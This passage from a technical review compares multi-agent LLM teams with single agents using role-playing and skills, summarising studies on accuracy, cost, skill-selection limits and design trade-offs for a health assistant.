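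Anchan and Sen then measured both effects with a real model on a ledger task. From the measurements, they predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would overtake a single agent at 10 transactions. They tested 20, 50 and 100 transactions, giving both systems the same thinking budget per step. The chain did better each time, and its success rate was within 9 points of the prediction. They did not test shorter ledgers, so the crossover point is unconfirmed, and the results cover one task and one model.

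Dividing the work succeeded in two studies. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step puzzle without an error by making each step a separate small task. Jwalapuram and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context by using a division of work that experts had designed. In the same study, six automatically designed teams did worse than a majority vote in almost every case.

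In a health assistant, checking a year of food entries one by one would resemble the ledger more than answering a question about last week's sleep would.

### Evidence that only one agent has

The second assumption fails when a sub-agent supplies new information, for example when the data agent reports on the user's sleep records and the coach cannot open them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers agents that share some context and also each have evidence of their own. Messages between them can add information if and only if this private evidence adds something about the answer beyond the shared context. Sometimes the evidence is useful only in combination. In his example, each of three agents sees one random digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Any two digits leave both answers equally likely, but all three determine the answer.

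A team with a data agent is best compared with a single agent that can open the same records. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, prove that voting and debate can never be more informative than pooling everything the agents privately know. A single agent with the data agent's tables and tools has access to that pool. The data agent's private evidence therefore gives a team an advantage over a coach without the records, but not, in principle, over a single agent that can open them.

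Agents may also fail to combine what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on Hidden Profile, a task that splits the evidence among the agents, and found that debate did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes further calculation on the same records from access to new ones. For example, a critic can, without opening another record, notice that a schedule exceeds capacity. A single agent could do the same with more computation.

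Experiments that compare ways of coordinating agents often change the model, prompts or tools as well. To isolate the effect of coordination, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compares five ways of coordinating agents that share the same model, prompt template and tools. Each was used to forecast 100 prediction markets with web search turned off. No two differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. But total compute varied between the five, and 100 markets are too few to reveal small differences.

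### One model in every role

One agent that has all the evidence may also be able to play all the roles. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), Jiawei Xu and colleagues took workflows whose agents all ran on the same model and had one agent carry them out in a single conversation. At each step, the program adds the next role's instructions to the end of the conversation, and the model replies in that role with all the earlier work in its context.

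A single agent that plays each role in turn provably gives the same results as separate agents if tools return the same result each time, the choice of the next role depends only on the visible conversation, and the model's random choices are fixed or shared. The proof also assumes that every separate agent sees the full history, which real sub-agents rarely do, so it does not cover teams whose members see different text.

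A single agent can also reuse text it has already processed in the conversation, an advantage that separate agents partly lose. If three agents each read the same 10,000 tokens, they process 30,000 in total, while one agent playing all three roles processes 10,000.

The researchers tested workflows from AFlow, a program that searches for a good arrangement of agents, with GPT-4o mini in every role.

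| Test | Accuracy, separate agents | Accuracy, one agent | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1% | 91.1% | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8% | 78.8% | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.6% | 92.9% | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 55.6% | 53.8% | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 72.1% | 68.4% | $1.44 | $0.53 |
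| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 83.1% | 81.1% | $0.77 | $0.35 |

The single agent cost 35% less in total and scored 1.2 points lower on average, with the largest drop on HotpotQA. Xu and colleagues then built OneFlow, which searches for workflows with fewer agents and longer prompts. When one agent carried out OneFlow's workflows, it was at least as accurate as the separate agents on all six tests and cost 20% less in total.

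The savings are estimates based on what GPT-4o mini would cost under ideal reuse of processed text, because the researchers could not control how OpenAI reuses it. They measured speed with the open model Qwen-3 8B on HumanEval. With AFlow's workflow, one agent took 53.5 seconds and separate agents took 55.0. With OneFlow's workflow, one agent was slightly slower, at 4.8 seconds against 4.3. Using one agent instead of separate agents raised accuracy from 86.8% to 90.5% with AFlow's workflow and barely changed it with OneFlow's.

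### From agents to skills

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, goes a step further and turns each agent into one or more skills. In her definition, a skill has a short description that helps the model decide when to use it, a set of instructions, and sometimes a tool. The conversion has three steps:

1. Break each agent's role description into separate abilities, such as reviewing code.
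2. Decide which abilities need an outside tool and which the model can carry out by reasoning alone.
3. Replace the messages between agents with instructions on the form in which each skill should leave its result for the next.

Li compared three small teams running on GPT-4o mini with single agents that did the same work. One team had a decomposer, a solver and a verifier working on school maths problems. The single agent did all three jobs in one reply, with a labelled part for each. On average across the three comparisons, the single agents used 53.7% fewer tokens and took 49.5% less time than the teams.

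Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on the maths problems and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA, where Xu and colleagues saw a loss with AFlow's workflow. Both versions scored 100% on the coding task, but Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked. The scores are all multiples of 2%, which would fit about 50 questions per task, so the changes in accuracy would be only one or two questions.

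These tests also did not require the agent to choose a skill, because it used all of them every time in a fixed order.

#### How many skills are too many?

Li tested choice separately. She wrote up to 200 artificial skills and gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o requests that each matched exactly one. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. She fitted this curve, where N is the number of skills:

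accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

For GPT-4o mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 92 and γ is 1.72. Accuracy falls to half its maximum when N equals κ. The fitted curve declines smoothly, although Li compares the pattern to a phase transition.

The similarity of the skills mattered more than their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When Li added a similar skill for each one, such as "compute the average" beside "calculate the sum", accuracy fell by 7 to 30 points. With two similar skills for each, it fell by 17 to 63 points. Longer instructions inside the skills made no clear difference.

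Having the model pick a group of related skills and then one skill from that group recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 60 or more skills, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. Both models are now old and the skills were artificial, so the exact limits probably do not hold for current systems. The advice to write descriptions that distinguish similar skills still seems sound.

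### Do teams gain less from better models?

Much of the work on multi-agent teams dates from when single models were weaker. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to repeat three published comparisons that had used early ChatGPT models.

| Test and team | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Gemini alone | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, MetaGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
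| MBPP, a coder with analyst and tester roles | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K, debate | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The teams' lead over single agents fell from 20.7, 16 and 8 points to 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8. (The paper prints 20.7 as 10.7.) There were fewer errors left to correct, but that does not explain the whole drop, because the teams also corrected a smaller share of them. That share fell from 63% to 31% on HumanEval and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K.

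The teams were also expensive. On eight of nine datasets, they read between 4 and 220 times as many tokens as the single agent.

Debate kept a clear lead on AIME, a set of 60 difficult competition maths problems, but its size depended on the model. GPT-3.5 solved none alone and one with debate. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 15 to 23, and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 53 to 55. By the 45% threshold, both GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash should have gained, but GPT-3.5 was apparently too weak to benefit. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the debating team used about 20 times as many tokens as the single agent, which answered only once, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

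Gao and colleagues found cases where communication between agents did harm. In one debate, a solver reached the correct answer, 55. The summariser reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the same solver answered 28. In the coding team, reviewers listed so many unusual cases that the coder broke a working program.

The researchers suggest trying the single agent first and calling the team only if the answer fails a check. On HumanEval, this scored 94.5%, compared with 90.2% for the single agent alone and 93.3% for the team alone, and used about a third of the team's tokens. But the check used the benchmark's own tests, and an assistant answering a health question has no such tests.

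Their other proposal is to have a model rate the difficulty of each request and send only the hard ones to the team, which requires no answer key. On a mix of easy and hard maths problems, this was about 2% more accurate than always using the team, at half the cost.

### Three skills for a health assistant

Google's three specialists would be fairly easy to convert into a single agent with skills, because they run on one model and the coach normally runs after the other two. The agent would have a data skill with rules for planning an analysis, a knowledge skill with rules for searching and citing, and a coaching skill with rules on when to give advice.

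Given the request about last week's sleep, the agent would load the data skill and then the coaching skill, with no handoff in between.

Choosing among three skills should cause few mistakes. With one skill for each of the 26 question types that Google identified, the accuracy of that choice would be about 87% on Li's curve for GPT-4o mini. The main risk would be confusing similar skills, since one that calculates changes in sleep and one that explains them could easily have descriptions that sound alike. An orchestrator has the same problem when it chooses a sub-agent.

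It is less clear whether one agent could follow the conflicting rules of the knowledge agent and the coach. In Xu and colleagues' method, the instructions for earlier roles stay in the conversation, so the context would still contain the knowledge agent's rule to be comprehensive while the agent followed the coach's rule to be brief. A program could delete the old instructions, but the model would then have to process the text after them again. The roles in Li's and Xu and colleagues' tests mostly support one another, as solving and verifying do, so the tests provide little evidence on conflicting rules.

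Google's own comparison does not settle the question either, because its single agent lacked the coaching instructions and had fewer model calls than the team.

Skills cannot replace separate agents in every respect. Li lists private information, parallel work, opposing aims and different models as cases where the conversion fails. In a health assistant, these would matter in four ways:

- **Separate permissions.** A skill shares its context with everything else the agent does. A search sub-agent that never receives the user's medical records cannot put them into a web query or reveal them to a malicious page. Instructions in a skill can forbid this but cannot make it impossible.
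- **Different models.** A small model could handle simple lookups and a stronger one could write the advice. Models cannot reuse one another's processing, so the handoff costs more. In a trial by Xu and colleagues, an automatically designed mix of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as the better of the two models alone.
- **Parallel work.** One agent writes one thing at a time, although it can start several tool calls at once. Separate agents could read a user's medical records, food diary and training history simultaneously, which would shorten the wait for a yearly review.
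- **Independent checks.** An agent that loads a checking skill still has its own reasoning in its context, so it lacks the fresh view that Cognition's separate reviewer has.
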